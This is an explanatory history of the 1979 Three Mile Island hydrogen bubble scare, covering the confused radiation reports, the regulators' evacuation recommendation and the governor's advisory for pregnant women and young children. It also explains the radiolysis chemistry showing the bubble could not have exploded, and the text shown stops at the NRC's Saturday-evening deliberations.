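# The Three Mile Island hydrogen bubble scare and evacuation advisory, March 30 to April 9, 1979

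## What had gone wrong by March 30, and who was supposed to inform the public?

The Three Mile Island hydrogen bubble scare began on Friday, March 30, 1979, two days after a reactor accident at the nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Federal regulators misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles of the plant to leave. Over the weekend, regulators wrongly feared that hydrogen trapped in the damaged reactor might explode. About 140,000 people left the area. Thornburgh lifted the advisory on April 9.

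Metropolitan Edison (Met-Ed), a subsidiary of General Public Utilities (GPU), ran the two-reactor station. The damaged reactor, Unit 2 (TMI-2), had held its operating license for only 13 months. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) published the first full official account of the accident. The twelve-member panel is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, Dartmouth College president John Kemeny.

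### How the reactor lost its cooling

In TMI-2, pumps pushed water through a core of some 100 tons of uranium, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. The uranium sat in 36,816 thin rods with a casing, called cladding, of zirconium alloy. Just after 4:00 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, the pumps stopped in a separate water loop that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor water grew hotter and expanded, a relief valve opened to let off pressure, and within seconds the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed. But radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent of what fission had produced, so the core still needed water.

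The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system, and the water level was rising in the one tank where they could read it, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The remaining water soon began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into that tank, which made it seem that the system had plenty. In the first 100 minutes the system lost some 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have come through undamaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the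 emergency pumps alone.

By about 6:00 a.m. the top of the core stood above the water. At roughly 2,200°F, zirconium begins to react with steam:

Zr + 2 H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2 H₂

Zirconium takes the oxygen out of the steam and leaves hydrogen. The reaction also gives off heat, so a core that has started to oxidize gets hotter. The commission estimated that 1,000 to 1,300 pounds of hydrogen formed, which by this equation means that about 10 to 13 metric tons of zirconium had oxidized. Part of the gas escaped with the steam through the stuck valve into the containment building, the sealed concrete structure around the reactor. The rest stayed in the system, and some of it collected at the top of the reactor vessel, the steel tank that holds the core, forming what was later called the "hydrogen bubble."

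At 1:50 p.m. on Wednesday, hydrogen burned in the containment building, which was full of air and so supplied the oxygen. People in the control room heard a thud, and a strip chart recorded a sudden pressure rise of 28 pounds per square inch. One supervisor looked at the chart within a minute or two and thought the spike might be an instrument fault. Others thought the noise was a ventilation damper slamming shut. Nobody recognized it as burning hydrogen until late Thursday. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned of it only on Friday, just as regulators were starting to ask whether the hydrogen still in the reactor vessel could explode too.

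In October 1979, the commission estimated that the cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods and that several feet of the upper core had crumbled into the gaps between them. Experts disagreed about whether any fuel had melted. According to one NRC study, anything from zero to a few tons could have melted, by a process that Argonne National Laboratory thought unlikely to have happened. The commission warned that nobody would know for certain until workers had recovered and examined the core.

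The estimate was far too low. *Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994), a review by two NRC officials of fifteen years of cleanup and inspection, reported that at least 45 percent of the core, or 62 metric tons, had melted. About 19 metric tons had flowed to the bottom of the reactor vessel, where one patch of steel about a meter across reached 1,075 to 1,100°C, but the vessel held. The first correction took four years to appear, mostly because it was so difficult to look inside a wrecked and highly radioactive vessel. Everyone who made decisions in the week of the accident therefore underestimated the damage to the core, including those who later seemed to have been too frightened.

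### Who had which duties

Met-Ed was responsible for preventing or limiting any release of radiation and for notifying the government agencies named in its emergency plan. Several government bodies shared responsibility for protecting people beyond the plant boundary.

At the federal level, five commissioners, with Joseph Hendrie as chairman, led the NRC from offices in Washington. Most of their staff worked in the Maryland suburbs, and in an emergency the senior staff gathered at an Incident Response Center in Bethesda. The NRC could recommend an evacuation to the state but could not order one. The Kemeny Commission could not determine the commissioners' precise role in an emergency and found evidence that they were unclear about it too.

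Governor Thornburgh was responsible for deciding whether to evacuate people, and his lieutenant governor, William Scranton III, oversaw the state's emergency preparedness. The Bureau of Radiation Protection, a small office under Thomas Gerusky within the state's Department of Environmental Resources, gave Thornburgh technical advice on radiation. The Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency (PEMA), under Oran Henderson, would have carried out an evacuation through the counties, and it relied on the bureau for reports on conditions at the plant. County and local governments were primarily responsible for acting once they were notified. Kevin Molloy was the emergency preparedness director for Dauphin County, which includes both Harrisburg and Three Mile Island.

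Some of the notification arrangements worked on Wednesday morning. Met-Ed telephoned PEMA at about 7:00 a.m., and William Dornsife, a nuclear engineer at the Bureau of Radiation Protection, was soon on the phone with the control room. He overheard the order to clear an adjoining building and thought, "This is the biggie." The call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, so the NRC didn't learn of the accident until the office opened at 7:45. Harrisburg's mayor, Paul Doutrich, found out at 9:15, when a Boston radio station asked him what he was doing about the nuclear emergency.

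The written emergency plans were limited. The NRC required Met-Ed to plan only for a "low population zone" around the plant. A utility set this zone by calculating where a person would receive at least 25,000 millirems (a millirem is a unit of radiation dose) over the whole course of a hypothetical, very serious accident. Because that dose is so high, the zone was small, with a radius of 2 miles at Three Mile Island. Pennsylvania was stricter and required plans out to 5 miles. The three nearest counties had such plans, covering about 25,000 people, but the plans did not detail how an evacuation would work. The commission found that no community within 5 miles had its own emergency plan, though its narrative describes the council of Goldsboro, a borough across the river, discussing an evacuation plan on Wednesday night. The council may have meant the county's plan. Nobody had ever considered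 evacuating a 10-mile circle, which would have included several hospitals, whereas there were none within 5 miles.

The commission found evidence that the NRC had given emergency planning a low priority because it trusted the safety equipment and did not want to raise public concern about nuclear power. States could submit emergency plans for the NRC's approval, but a plant could be licensed in a state without an approved plan. Pennsylvania had no approved plan at the time of the accident.

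Neither Met-Ed nor the NRC had prepared a plan for telling the public what was happening. Whoever answered the phone or spoke to reporters became a spokesman. On the first two days, the spokesmen were company publicists, the lieutenant governor, a state engineer and an NRC inspector, each of whom knew a different part of the facts.

### Reassurance and mistrust, March 28 and 29

A new film had given people near the plant a reason to distrust utilities. *The China Syndrome* opened in more than six hundred American theaters twelve days before the accident. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a historical study sponsored by the NRC, the film shows a California reactor coming close to a meltdown. The company passes this off as a routine malfunction, and a physicist warns that such an accident could "render an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable."

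Met-Ed's first public statements played down the accident. When the news director of WKBO, a Harrisburg music station, called on Wednesday morning, the company's communications manager told him that a general emergency was a "red-tape" matter and that the public was in no danger. WKBO broadcast this at 8:25. An hour earlier Gary Miller, the plant's station manager, had declared the general emergency, which at Three Mile Island meant an incident with "the potential for serious radiological consequences" for the public. Around 11:00 a.m. Met-Ed's head office assured Robert Reid, the mayor of Middletown, that no radioactive particles had escaped. Reid got into his car, turned on the radio and heard about twenty seconds later that they had. The same Met-Ed representative called him back at 4:00 p.m. with an update.

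Scranton had similar trouble. At a morning press conference he passed on Met-Ed's assurance that everything was under control and that monitoring had found no increase in normal radiation levels. Then Dornsife, answering questions beside him, mentioned that radioactive iodine had been detected in Goldsboro, a reading that later proved false. Dornsife had learned of it minutes before and had not had time to tell Scranton. Until noon, Met-Ed's publicists kept denying any release beyond the island while some of the company's executives were acknowledging one. That afternoon John Herbein, the company's vice president for generation, told Scranton that he had left certain releases out of a press briefing because the subject "didn't come up."

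At 4:30 p.m. Scranton told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe" and that Met-Ed had given "conflicting information." He also wrongly identified steam from the plant as a source of the radiation. The Kemeny Commission later concluded that Met-Ed had tried to minimize the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious, but that nobody had attempted a systematic cover-up. The publicists' denials look more like ignorance than lying, since word of the releases had not reached them, but the effect on Scranton and the mayors was much the same.

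Measured radiation off the island was low. Readings in Middletown on Wednesday afternoon were 1 to 2 millirems per hour, and at that rate a person would have had to stay outdoors for at least two days to receive a year's worth of natural background radiation. On Thursday, PEMA told the counties that there was no danger to the public and that the reactor's condition was improving. At 2:10 p.m., a helicopter measured a brief burst of 3,000 millirems per hour just above the plant's vent. The report caused no great concern at NRC headquarters, although a much lower reading alarmed the same offices the next morning.

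Late that afternoon Thornburgh held a press conference at which Charles Gallina, the NRC's lead inspector at the site, announced that the danger was over for people off the island. Thornburgh did not believe him at the time. The NRC, like the company, had now reassured the public more than the evidence justified.

A dispute over wastewater began during the same hours. Since Wednesday, Met-Ed had been holding back water from toilets, showers, laundry and leaks that it normally discharged into the Susquehanna River. Some radioactive gas had got into the water, though at levels within the NRC's limits. The tanks now held nearly 400,000 gallons and were about to overflow. Gallina and a colleague at the regional office said they had no objection to a discharge. Met-Ed notified the Bureau of Radiation Protection and began releasing the water, but did not tell the press or the towns downstream.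 When Hendrie heard of the release, he did not know where the water came from and worried about how people would react to any release of radiation, so he ordered a halt. About 40,000 gallons had already gone into the river by 6:00 p.m.

That left the tanks about as full as before. Officials could see that the discharge was necessary, but nobody wanted to authorize it. NRC officials at the site and the governor's aides spent hours on the wording of a press release. The Department of Environmental Resources finally issued a statement that it "reluctantly agrees that the action must be taken," and the discharge resumed shortly after midnight. The water was close to harmless, but in one evening the NRC had approved its release, the NRC's chairman had stopped it, and the state had apologized for allowing it.

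### Two days without a clear picture

On Thursday afternoon the NRC did not yet know what had happened to the core, so Gallina had not been hiding anything. The agency took about two days to realize that the damage was extensive and that a hydrogen bubble existed.

Senior officials in Bethesda found it extremely difficult to get up-to-date information, partly because of poor communications. On Wednesday the regional office had a line to the TMI-2 control room by 7:50 a.m. and relayed what it learned to Bethesda. Five inspectors reached the island at 10:05. Gallina stationed himself in the control room of the undamaged Unit 1, took reports from two colleagues in the TMI-2 control room and passed them on by telephone. Rising radiation had by then forced everyone in the TMI-2 control room to wear filter masks, which made it hard to talk. An observation about the reactor might therefore pass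 from an operator to an inspector, then to Gallina in another building, and only then to Bethesda.

Poor telephone links were only part of the problem, because the people at the plant did not understand the accident either. Several instruments had gone off scale, and the printer that logged alarms ran more than two hours behind events. Miller testified that even when the radiation levels had convinced him of some fuel damage, he did not really believe that the core had been substantially uncovered. With a perfect line to Bethesda on Wednesday afternoon, plant staff would mostly have passed on the same misjudgment, although they might also have described the pressure chart to someone who could interpret it.

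At 6:30 p.m. on Thursday, soon after the governor's press conference, Gallina and another NRC inspector, James Higgins, received a laboratory analysis of the reactor's cooling water. It showed far more core damage than either had expected. Higgins telephoned the governor's office at 10:00 p.m. to report the result and warn that further releases of radiation were now considered more likely, although conditions inside the plant had not changed since the afternoon. Communication with the NRC's offices in Bethesda remained poor until Harold Denton, the agency's head of reactor regulation, reached the site on Friday afternoon and got a White House line. That morning, while still in Bethesda, Denton had directed a colleague to tell Pennsylvania that the NRC's senior staff recommended an evacuation. They based the recommendation on a radiation reading without knowing where it had been taken.

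## Why did the governor advise pregnant women and young children to leave?

The reading came from gas that the operators of TMI-2 had released on purpose. Water from the reactor normally passed through a makeup tank in the auxiliary building before pumps returned it to the core. The pressure was lower in the tank than in the reactor, so dissolved gas came out of the water, as it does when someone opens a bottle of soda. The damaged fuel had made this gas radioactive. On Thursday the operators had let it out in short bursts. By early Friday the gas pressure had forced open a relief valve, and water that the core might need was draining into a storage tank.

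At 7:10 a.m. the operators opened a vent on the makeup tank, and this time left it open. James Floyd, the supervisor of operations at TMI-2, had ordered the gas transferred to a waste gas decay tank for storage. According to the Kemeny Commission, Floyd knew that the pipes leaked and that some gas would escape outdoors, but considered the step necessary and did not consult senior managers. At 8:01, a helicopter he had requested recorded 1,200 millirems per hour 130 feet above the vent stack. The reading soon fell, and Floyd was not alarmed, because Thursday's bursts had produced peaks at least as high without much effect beyond the island. The gas thinned as it drifted, and the rate at the site boundary was 14 millirems per hour.

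### Two figures of 1,200

Floyd worried that the vent valve might stick open and that people downwind might then have to leave. Unable to reach PEMA, he called Dauphin County's emergency office at 8:34 and asked it to have PEMA call the plant. Carl Kuehn of PEMA called at 8:40. According to Walker, the two men later gave incompatible accounts of the conversation. Floyd insisted that he had reported an intentional, controlled release. Kuehn wrote "uncontrolled release" in PEMA's log, along with a suggestion that an evacuation might be necessary, and told colleagues that Floyd was "going ape." At about the same time, another Met-Ed employee correctly told PEMA that the readings were 1,200 directly above the stack and 14 and falling at the boundary.

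PEMA's director, Oran Henderson, told Lieutenant Governor Scranton about both calls but mistakenly said the release came from the cooling tower. Scranton told Paul Critchlow, the governor's press secretary. Critchlow asked Karl Abraham, an NRC press officer in Harrisburg, what he knew, and at about 9:00 Abraham called the Incident Response Center in Bethesda to find out.

Senior NRC staff there were discussing a different problem, a report that the plant's waste gas decay tanks were full. If they were, relief valves would open and let radioactive gas escape continuously. The report was false. Lake Barrett, a section leader, had helped the evening before to calculate how fast gas would escape in such a case. His superiors now asked what dose that would give people off the site. Barrett did a quick calculation and answered 1,200 millirems per hour at ground level, by the plant's north gate.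 Within 10 or 15 seconds, he later testified, somebody in the room announced that Three Mile Island had reported a reading of 1,200. Kemeny called this a "horrible coincidence."

The helicopter had measured fresh gas just above a stack, while Barrett had predicted the dose on the ground from tanks that were not full. But to the officials in the room, the measurement seemed to confirm the prediction. The boundary reading would have shown them the mistake, because the dose rate fell by a factor of about 85 between the stack and the boundary that morning. A rate of 1,200 at the gate would therefore have implied roughly 100,000 above the stack. Without the boundary reading, officials in Bethesda had only a figure that exceeded the federal guidelines for protecting the public. At that rate, a person outdoors would have received a year's natural background dose in about five minutes.

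### The recommendation to evacuate

Denton had gone home on Thursday evening before the laboratory analysis showed how badly the core was damaged. He came in on Friday expecting good news, but what he heard shook his confidence that the NRC understood the plant, and the 1,200 reading was "the last straw." Denton and the other senior staff agreed without dissent to recommend an evacuation. They assumed that the reading came from off the island and that the release would continue or recur, and nobody called the plant to check. Denton tried to reach the commissioners, failed, and decided not to wait. He told Harold Collins, who handled emergency planning with the states, to call Pennsylvania. Denton later testified that he gave no weight to the hardship an evacuation might cause, because he thought it was essential to move quickly.

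Collins could not get through to the Bureau of Radiation Protection, so at 9:15 he called PEMA. He advised Henderson to evacuate people out to 10 miles downwind, a distance he had apparently chosen himself. Shortly afterward, Denton told the commissioners that the distance was 5 miles. Henderson, whose plans extended only 5 miles, proposed starting with that area.

In 35 minutes, officials had passed the report from PEMA to the lieutenant governor, the press secretary, an NRC press officer and Bethesda, and back to PEMA as federal advice to evacuate. Walker considers the staff's recommendation judicious given what they knew, which is fair to their motives, but they could easily have found out more. PEMA already had the boundary reading of 14, and Collins could have learned it by asking Henderson. Collins knew that the helicopter had taken its reading above the stack, but he favored an evacuation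 because he thought conditions at the plant were deteriorating.

Henderson called Kevin Molloy, Dauphin County's emergency director, at 9:25 and told him to expect an evacuation order in five minutes. Half an hour earlier, PEMA had told Molloy that no evacuation was needed. Molloy alerted every fire department within 10 miles and warned listeners on radio station WHP that an evacuation might be coming. Telephone traffic around Harrisburg rose to about six times its normal level. At the plant, NRC inspector Charles Gallina learned of his own agency's recommendation when an angry Met-Ed employee, whose wife had heard the news on the radio, confronted him. Gallina checked the radiation readings, heard from a colleague that things were improving, and called Bethesda to try to get the recommendation withdrawn.

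The state's radiation staff were just as angry. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the bureau, had readings from his own staff, the Department of Energy and an NRC helicopter, and none showed anything significant off the island. Gallina agreed with him by telephone. Gerusky's colleagues William Dornsife and Margaret Reilly demanded that Collins name the officials who had decided on an evacuation. Collins would say only they were "a lot of big wheels." Gerusky tried to call the governor, found the lines busy and walked to the capitol to argue against an evacuation in person.

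### Advice to stay indoors

Thornburgh had not acted on the recommendation. He had never heard of Collins, and he suspected PEMA of being too eager to carry out an evacuation. He later described its attitude as "all dressed up with no place to go." He wanted to know whether Collins spoke for the NRC, so he tried to reach its chairman, Joseph Hendrie.

Hendrie and the other commissioners had been meeting in Washington since about 9:30, with a speakerphone connection to Bethesda. They did not know what had caused the release, how long it had lasted or what dose it had produced off the site. When Hendrie and Thornburgh spoke at 10:07, Hendrie admitted that his information was not much better than the governor's. While they talked, Hendrie received new NRC aerial measurements from off the site, which were 20 to 25 millirems per hour and falling, and Gerusky gave Thornburgh a figure of 1.5. Thornburgh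 asked whether Collins had been justified in recommending an evacuation, and Hendrie said he didn't know.

Hendrie told the governor that no evacuation was needed, in effect overruling his own staff. But he was concerned that the plant might release more gas, so he suggested that people within 5 miles northeast of the plant, the downwind side, stay indoors for about half an hour.

Critchlow gave the public much broader advice, telling reporters that everyone within 10 miles of the plant, in any direction, should stay indoors and keep their windows shut. At about 11:20 a civil defense siren in Harrisburg went off, apparently by accident, and sounded for several minutes before Scranton had it silenced. Thornburgh did not lift the advice until that night.

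The 1,200 reading had meanwhile reached the White House. Jessica Mathews, of the National Security Council staff, learned of it from a news wire and from an NRC commissioner, and her superior told President Carter. As a young naval officer, Carter had helped to dismantle a damaged reactor at Chalk River in Canada, where he received a year's permitted dose of radiation in 89 seconds. He called Hendrie, promised better telephone links to the plant and asked for the best expert in the country to go there. Hendrie offered to send Denton or members of his senior staff, and Carter asked that Denton go himself. Carter added that if the NRC had doubts about evacuation, it should "err on the side of safety."

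Carter then called Thornburgh, who had asked Hendrie for a single expert he could rely on. Thornburgh complained that the NRC had overreacted. Carter told him Pennsylvania had been right to hold off and said he was sending Denton as his personal representative. Walker notes that neither man knew Denton was responsible for the recommendation they were criticizing.

### Hendrie's second call and the advisory

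By late morning the commissioners knew that off-site radiation was low and falling, but they thought the operators might have to vent more gas. Commissioner Peter Bradford asked his colleagues what they would do if they had a good friend near the plant with a pregnant wife and small children. They agreed informally that pregnant women and small children might be well advised to leave if they could do so without much disruption. Radiation posed a greater risk to them than to other people, and leaving would spare them even small doses from further venting.

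Gordon MacLeod, the state secretary of health, had recommended that pregnant women and children under 2 leave the area. One of his aides repeated this to Thornburgh just before Hendrie called again at about 11:40. Hendrie apologized for his staff's mistaken recommendation, and Thornburgh told him about MacLeod's proposal. Gerusky, who was listening over a speakerphone, recalled Hendrie replying that if he had a pregnant wife and small children in the area, he would "get them out because we don't know what is going to happen."

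Hendrie had therefore withdrawn one evacuation recommendation and supported a smaller one in the same conversation. The two positions were consistent. The staff had made the first recommendation because of a false belief about the dose people were already receiving. Hendrie now accepted that the dose was low, but he did not trust the plant, which he told the governor was "not under control."

Thornburgh and his aides extended MacLeod's proposal from children under 2 to all children below school age. They chose a radius of 5 miles because emergency plans already existed for that area and it seemed to leave an adequate margin of safety. They also closed the 23 schools inside it, which made things easier for parents with both younger and older children. Thornburgh announced the advisory shortly after 12:30 p.m. He said radiation was "no higher" than on Thursday, but the possibility of further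 releases had led him to exercise "the utmost of caution."

Ernest Sternglass, a physicist and critic of nuclear power, had called for the same measure on Thursday. He believed the radiation already released was a serious danger. Hendrie and Thornburgh rejected that claim and were guarding against possible future releases.

### Planning for 10 and 20 miles

At 12:40, minutes after the announcement, Roger Mattson, a division director in Denton's office, told the commissioners that the advisory was not enough. His best guess was that the core had been uncovered for a long time on Wednesday and had failed in ways that nobody had analyzed. The hydrogen bubble now made the core harder to cool. "I think we ought to be moving people," he said. The commissioners decided to wait for a report from Denton, who was on his way to the site.

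Hendrie took a middle position. At a White House meeting that began at 1:30, he described the plant as stable but warned that the bubble could interfere with cooling and lead to a serious release. If that happened, he thought, as many as 100,000 people would have to leave an area stretching 20 miles downwind. He expected 6 to 12 hours' warning. At 3:45 he gave Thornburgh much the same warning and put the chance of a major release at about 5 percent and the chance of a meltdown at perhaps 1 percent. Hendrie was an experienced engineer, but nobody had studied a reactor in this condition, and his estimates could easily have been too high or too low.

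On Friday morning PEMA recommended that the counties prepare to evacuate a 10-mile radius, and late that night it told them to plan for 20 miles. The 20-mile area included parts of six counties and contained 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

That was more than six times the number Hendrie had mentioned at the White House. Hendrie was thinking of an area downwind, but Pennsylvania planned to evacuate everyone within a given radius, and Thornburgh told Denton that evening that the state could not change its plans quickly. Henderson believed he could clear the 5-mile area in three hours with enough notice. State officials were much less confident about clearing a larger area.

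Federal health officials began looking for potassium iodide, a drug that fills the thyroid gland with ordinary iodine so that it cannot absorb the radioactive kind. No company was selling medical-grade potassium iodide in the quantities they needed. Shortly after 3:00 a.m. on Saturday, the Mallinckrodt Chemical Company agreed to make about 250,000 bottles, and the first shipment reached Harrisburg at about 1:30 a.m. on Sunday.

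Denton reached the site at about 2:00 p.m. on Friday. After talking to the people running the plant, he concluded that the reactor was far less of an immediate threat than he had thought in Bethesda. At 8:30 p.m. he met Thornburgh, who explained what an evacuation would involve. Denton later recalled learning that farmers would not leave their animals and that the Amish refused to leave under any conditions. He told the governor that nobody could fault the decision against a general evacuation, although attempts to shrink the bubble might still make one necessary. Thornburgh then lifted the advice to stay indoors and kept the advisory for pregnant women and preschool children.

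### Measured doses and possible releases

By noon on Friday, Hendrie and the Bureau of Radiation Protection had come to mostly agree on radiation levels, but they disagreed about how much weight to give them in deciding whether people should leave.

The bureau had good reason to rely on measurements, because several teams had taken readings and all had found low levels off the site. Gerusky's figure of 1.5 millirems per hour was in the same range as Wednesday's readings in Middletown. The NRC staff in Bethesda had erred that morning by giving a hypothetical release more weight than the readings available from the site.

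An evacuation would also have done harm. Thornburgh later told the Kemeny Commission that moving elderly people, intensive care patients and babies in incubators would cause deaths and injuries even if the evacuation was orderly, and so would the traffic. He thought a nuclear evacuation would be harder to control than one before a flood or hurricane, because people cannot see or smell radiation. Clearing a 5-mile circle might also prompt people much farther away to leave. Businesses would close and lay off workers. Thornburgh was willing to accept all this only if conditions at the plant made evacuation imperative, and on Friday no measurement suggested that they did.

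But Hendrie could not predict from a low reading at noon what the plant would release at 3:00. Friday's venting had surprised both the state and the NRC, and another release might have reached people near the plant before anyone could move them. Hendrie also knew that the core was badly damaged and that the NRC had repeatedly misjudged its condition. Advising pregnant women and families with small children to leave was a much smaller step than emptying hospitals and nursing homes. Most of those families could travel by car, and they would benefit most from avoiding even a modest dose.

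This is a good argument for precautions against more venting, but it works less well for the catastrophic release Hendrie also had in mind. He expected at least six hours' warning of such a release, twice the time Henderson needed to clear the 5-mile area, and it would have endangered everyone nearby, whatever their age. "We don't know what is going to happen" is also no guide to how many people should leave, and Mattson used much the same uncertainty to argue for a general evacuation. The 5-mile limit came mainly from the existing plans, and neither Hendrie nor Thornburgh had calculated that the danger ended there.

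The Kemeny Commission later estimated that no member of the public received more than 70 millirems from the accident. That is less than a year's natural background dose. At the rate Barrett had calculated for the north gate, a person would have received it in three and a half minutes. The bureau was therefore right about the radiation, and a general evacuation on Friday would have prevented very little exposure. A pregnant woman who followed the advisory avoided at most part of those 70 millirems.

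The doses are weaker evidence against Hendrie. He had put the chance of a major release at only about 5 percent, so the absence of one was the most likely outcome by his own estimate and cannot show whether 5 percent was too high. The later discovery that almost half the core had melted supports his doubts about its condition, though the reactor vessel also withstood far more damage than anyone in Washington or Harrisburg knew about on Friday.

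## Could the hydrogen bubble have exploded, and why did regulators think so?

On Friday the NRC worried about the hydrogen bubble mainly because it made the core harder to cool. That night Hendrie began to suspect that it might also explode. It could not have exploded, because hydrogen needs oxygen to burn and the bubble contained almost none. The chemist Harold Schwarz explained why in *Radiation Chemistry of the Three Mile River Accident* (1979), using calculations he had made for the NRC that weekend. By June the agency's own researchers agreed. Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor safety research, told Mattson in *Hydrogen/Oxygen Generation During the TMI Accident* (1979) that there had been "essentially no net production of oxygen gas."

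The bubble was dangerous in another way, which had nothing to do with oxygen.

### If the pressure fell

The gas at the top of the reactor vessel was at about 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure. To use the plant's long-term cooling pumps, the operators would eventually have to bring the pressure down. But gas expands as the pressure on it drops. At a constant temperature, pressure multiplied by volume stays the same, so at 300 psi a bubble of 1,000 cubic feet would have grown to:

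1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 3,300 cubic feet

The expanding gas would have pushed water down toward the core and might have uncovered the fuel again. Hydrogen dissolved in the water would also have come out of solution and added to the gas. In a table enclosed with Murley's memo, Louis Rib of the NRC calculated that a drop to 350 psi would release another 760 cubic feet.

On Friday evening the NRC asked engineers at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory about venting the bubble through the relief valve that had stuck open on Wednesday. They advised against it, then worked all night to test the idea on Semiscale, a small model of a reactor system with electrically heated rods instead of uranium. They used nitrogen in place of hydrogen. As the pressure fell from 1,100 to 380 psi over about an hour, the gas spread down to the pipe that carries hot water out of the vessel. The rods stayed cool,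 but about half the gas never left the system, according to Murley's log of the week. Most of that gas moved into the steam generators, where it could have blocked the flow of cooling water. Murley thought this was a strong argument for leaving the bubble where it was. The test was weaker evidence about the reactor's fuel, because the core in the model sat at a different height relative to the pipes.

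The operators could guard against the bubble expanding by keeping the pressure high, but oxygen might build up in it however carefully they ran the plant.

### The figures on Sunday morning

The oxygen would have come from radiolysis, the splitting of water by radiation. At about 9:00 a.m. on Sunday, April 1, Mattson and several colleagues met at the Incident Response Center to estimate how much oxygen the bubble held. Hendrie and two other commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Richard Kennedy, attended parts of the meeting. The group agreed that the bubble was already 5 percent oxygen, enough for it to burn, and was gaining 1 percent a day. At a higher concentration it could detonate, sending a shock wave through the gas. Mattson put that limit at 11 percent in testimony quoted by the Kemeny Commission, while Murley's log gives 12 percent. By these figures, the bubble could detonate in about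 a week.

The group also agreed that the gas would not ignite by itself below 900°F. The water around it averaged about 280°F, so even a flammable bubble would have needed something to set it off.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. One consultant predicted a pressure of 20,000 psi. Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, allowed for the damping effect of steam and calculated 3,000 to 4,000 psi, which earlier studies suggested the cooling system could withstand. An expert at the Naval Surface Weapons Center thought the vessel's wall would stretch by about 6 percent without breaking, but could not tell whether the pipes would hold the vessel down.

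A standard cubic foot is the amount of gas that fills a cubic foot at ordinary temperature and atmospheric pressure. The bubble held roughly 48,000 standard cubic feet of compressed gas, so an increase of 1 percent a day meant about 480 standard cubic feet of oxygen a day. In April John Larkins of the NRC calculated that radiolysis in the reactor system could produce at most about 1,700 standard cubic feet of hydrogen a day, ignoring any that turned back into water. Splitting water yields half as much oxygen as hydrogen, so the limit for oxygen was about 850 standard cubic feet a day, or 1.8 percent of the bubble. Mattson's 1 percent was therefore a plausible estimate of how much oxygen radiation could produce, but he wrongly assumed that the oxygen would last.

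### Why the oxygen did not build up

Radiation breaks water into fragments, some of which quickly form hydrogen and hydrogen peroxide. The peroxide can then decompose and release oxygen. But the fragments also include hydroxyl radicals (OH), which react with hydrogen:

OH + H₂ → H + H₂O

This reaction turns the radical into water and frees a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms then turn dissolved oxygen and peroxide back into water. Chemists call the overall process recombination. It works better with more hydrogen in the water, and operators of reactors like TMI-2 routinely keep some hydrogen in the cooling water to promote it. Frank Witt, an NRC engineer, put the minimum needed at about 2 cubic centimeters of hydrogen per kilogram of water. By Schwarz's figures, the water in TMI-2 held about 500 times as much.

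Schwarz tested whether anything could have stopped recombination. For every 100 electronvolts of radiation energy that water absorbs, radiolysis yields 0.4 molecules of hydrogen and 2.8 hydroxyl radicals. Each radical that reacts with hydrogen uses up one hydrogen molecule, so radiolysis adds no hydrogen overall if one in seven radicals reacts this way.

Impurities might have reacted with the radicals first, so Schwarz asked how much impurity that would take. At 400°F, the rate constant for the reaction between hydroxyl and hydrogen is 3.0 × 10⁸ liters per mole per second, and he estimated 0.046 moles of hydrogen in each liter of water. He assumed that every impurity reacted as fast as is physically possible, with a rate constant of 3 × 10¹⁰. If C is the concentration of impurities in moles per liter, the share of radicals that react with hydrogen is:

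(3.0 × 10⁸ × 0.046) ÷ (3.0 × 10⁸ × 0.046 + 3 × 10¹⁰ × C)

This share stays above one-seventh as long as C is below about 0.0028. For impurities with an atomic weight of 100, that is about 280 parts per million. Schwarz expected about 1 part per million in the reactor and certainly no more than 10. He considered the impurity level the most doubtful part of his analysis, but his estimate left a wide margin. The temperature he used was too high. Changing only that, to 280°F, lowers the threshold to about 165 parts per million, still far above the level he expected.

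Schwarz concluded that oxygen would level off at less than one part in a thousand of the bubble, a fiftieth of what the bubble needed to burn. By Schwarz's figures, recombination with hydrogen would remove any extra oxygen already there at about half a cubic foot an hour, measured at the bubble's pressure. That is 12 cubic feet a day, or 1.2 percent of a 1,000-cubic-foot bubble. The NRC thought the bubble was gaining oxygen at about that rate.

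Boiling can prevent recombination because steam carries dissolved hydrogen out of the water, and the water in TMI-2 had boiled on Wednesday. To allow for this, Honekamp, Gordon and colleagues assumed in *An Analysis of the Hydrogen Bubble Concerns in the Three-Mile Island Unit-2* that no recombination took place for the first 16 hours. They also included the oxygen from air dissolved in the emergency cooling water. They still found that oxygen could have amounted to only 0.7 percent of the hydrogen in the bubble. Once the boiling stopped, recombination would have cleared the oxygen from the water in less than five minutes, then removed more as it dissolved out of the bubble. Water may have kept boiling in badly damaged parts of the core, but the steam would have condensed in the cooler water around them.

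### How the NRC came to believe in the danger

Hendrie had done some calculations himself and did not like the answers. At about 9:30 p.m. on Friday, he asked Mattson to find out how fast oxygen was forming and whether the bubble could explode. Two NRC teams spent the weekend telephoning laboratories and consultants, with one team asking about oxygen and the other about combustion.

According to the Kemeny Commission, Mattson had estimates from four independent sources by about 2:00 p.m. on Saturday. They differed on the amount of oxygen, but all four told him that it was forming and that the bubble would take several days to become flammable. That afternoon he told the commissioners that two to three days was a conservative estimate. By the evening, his consultants were telling him that the bubble was already on the threshold of flammability.

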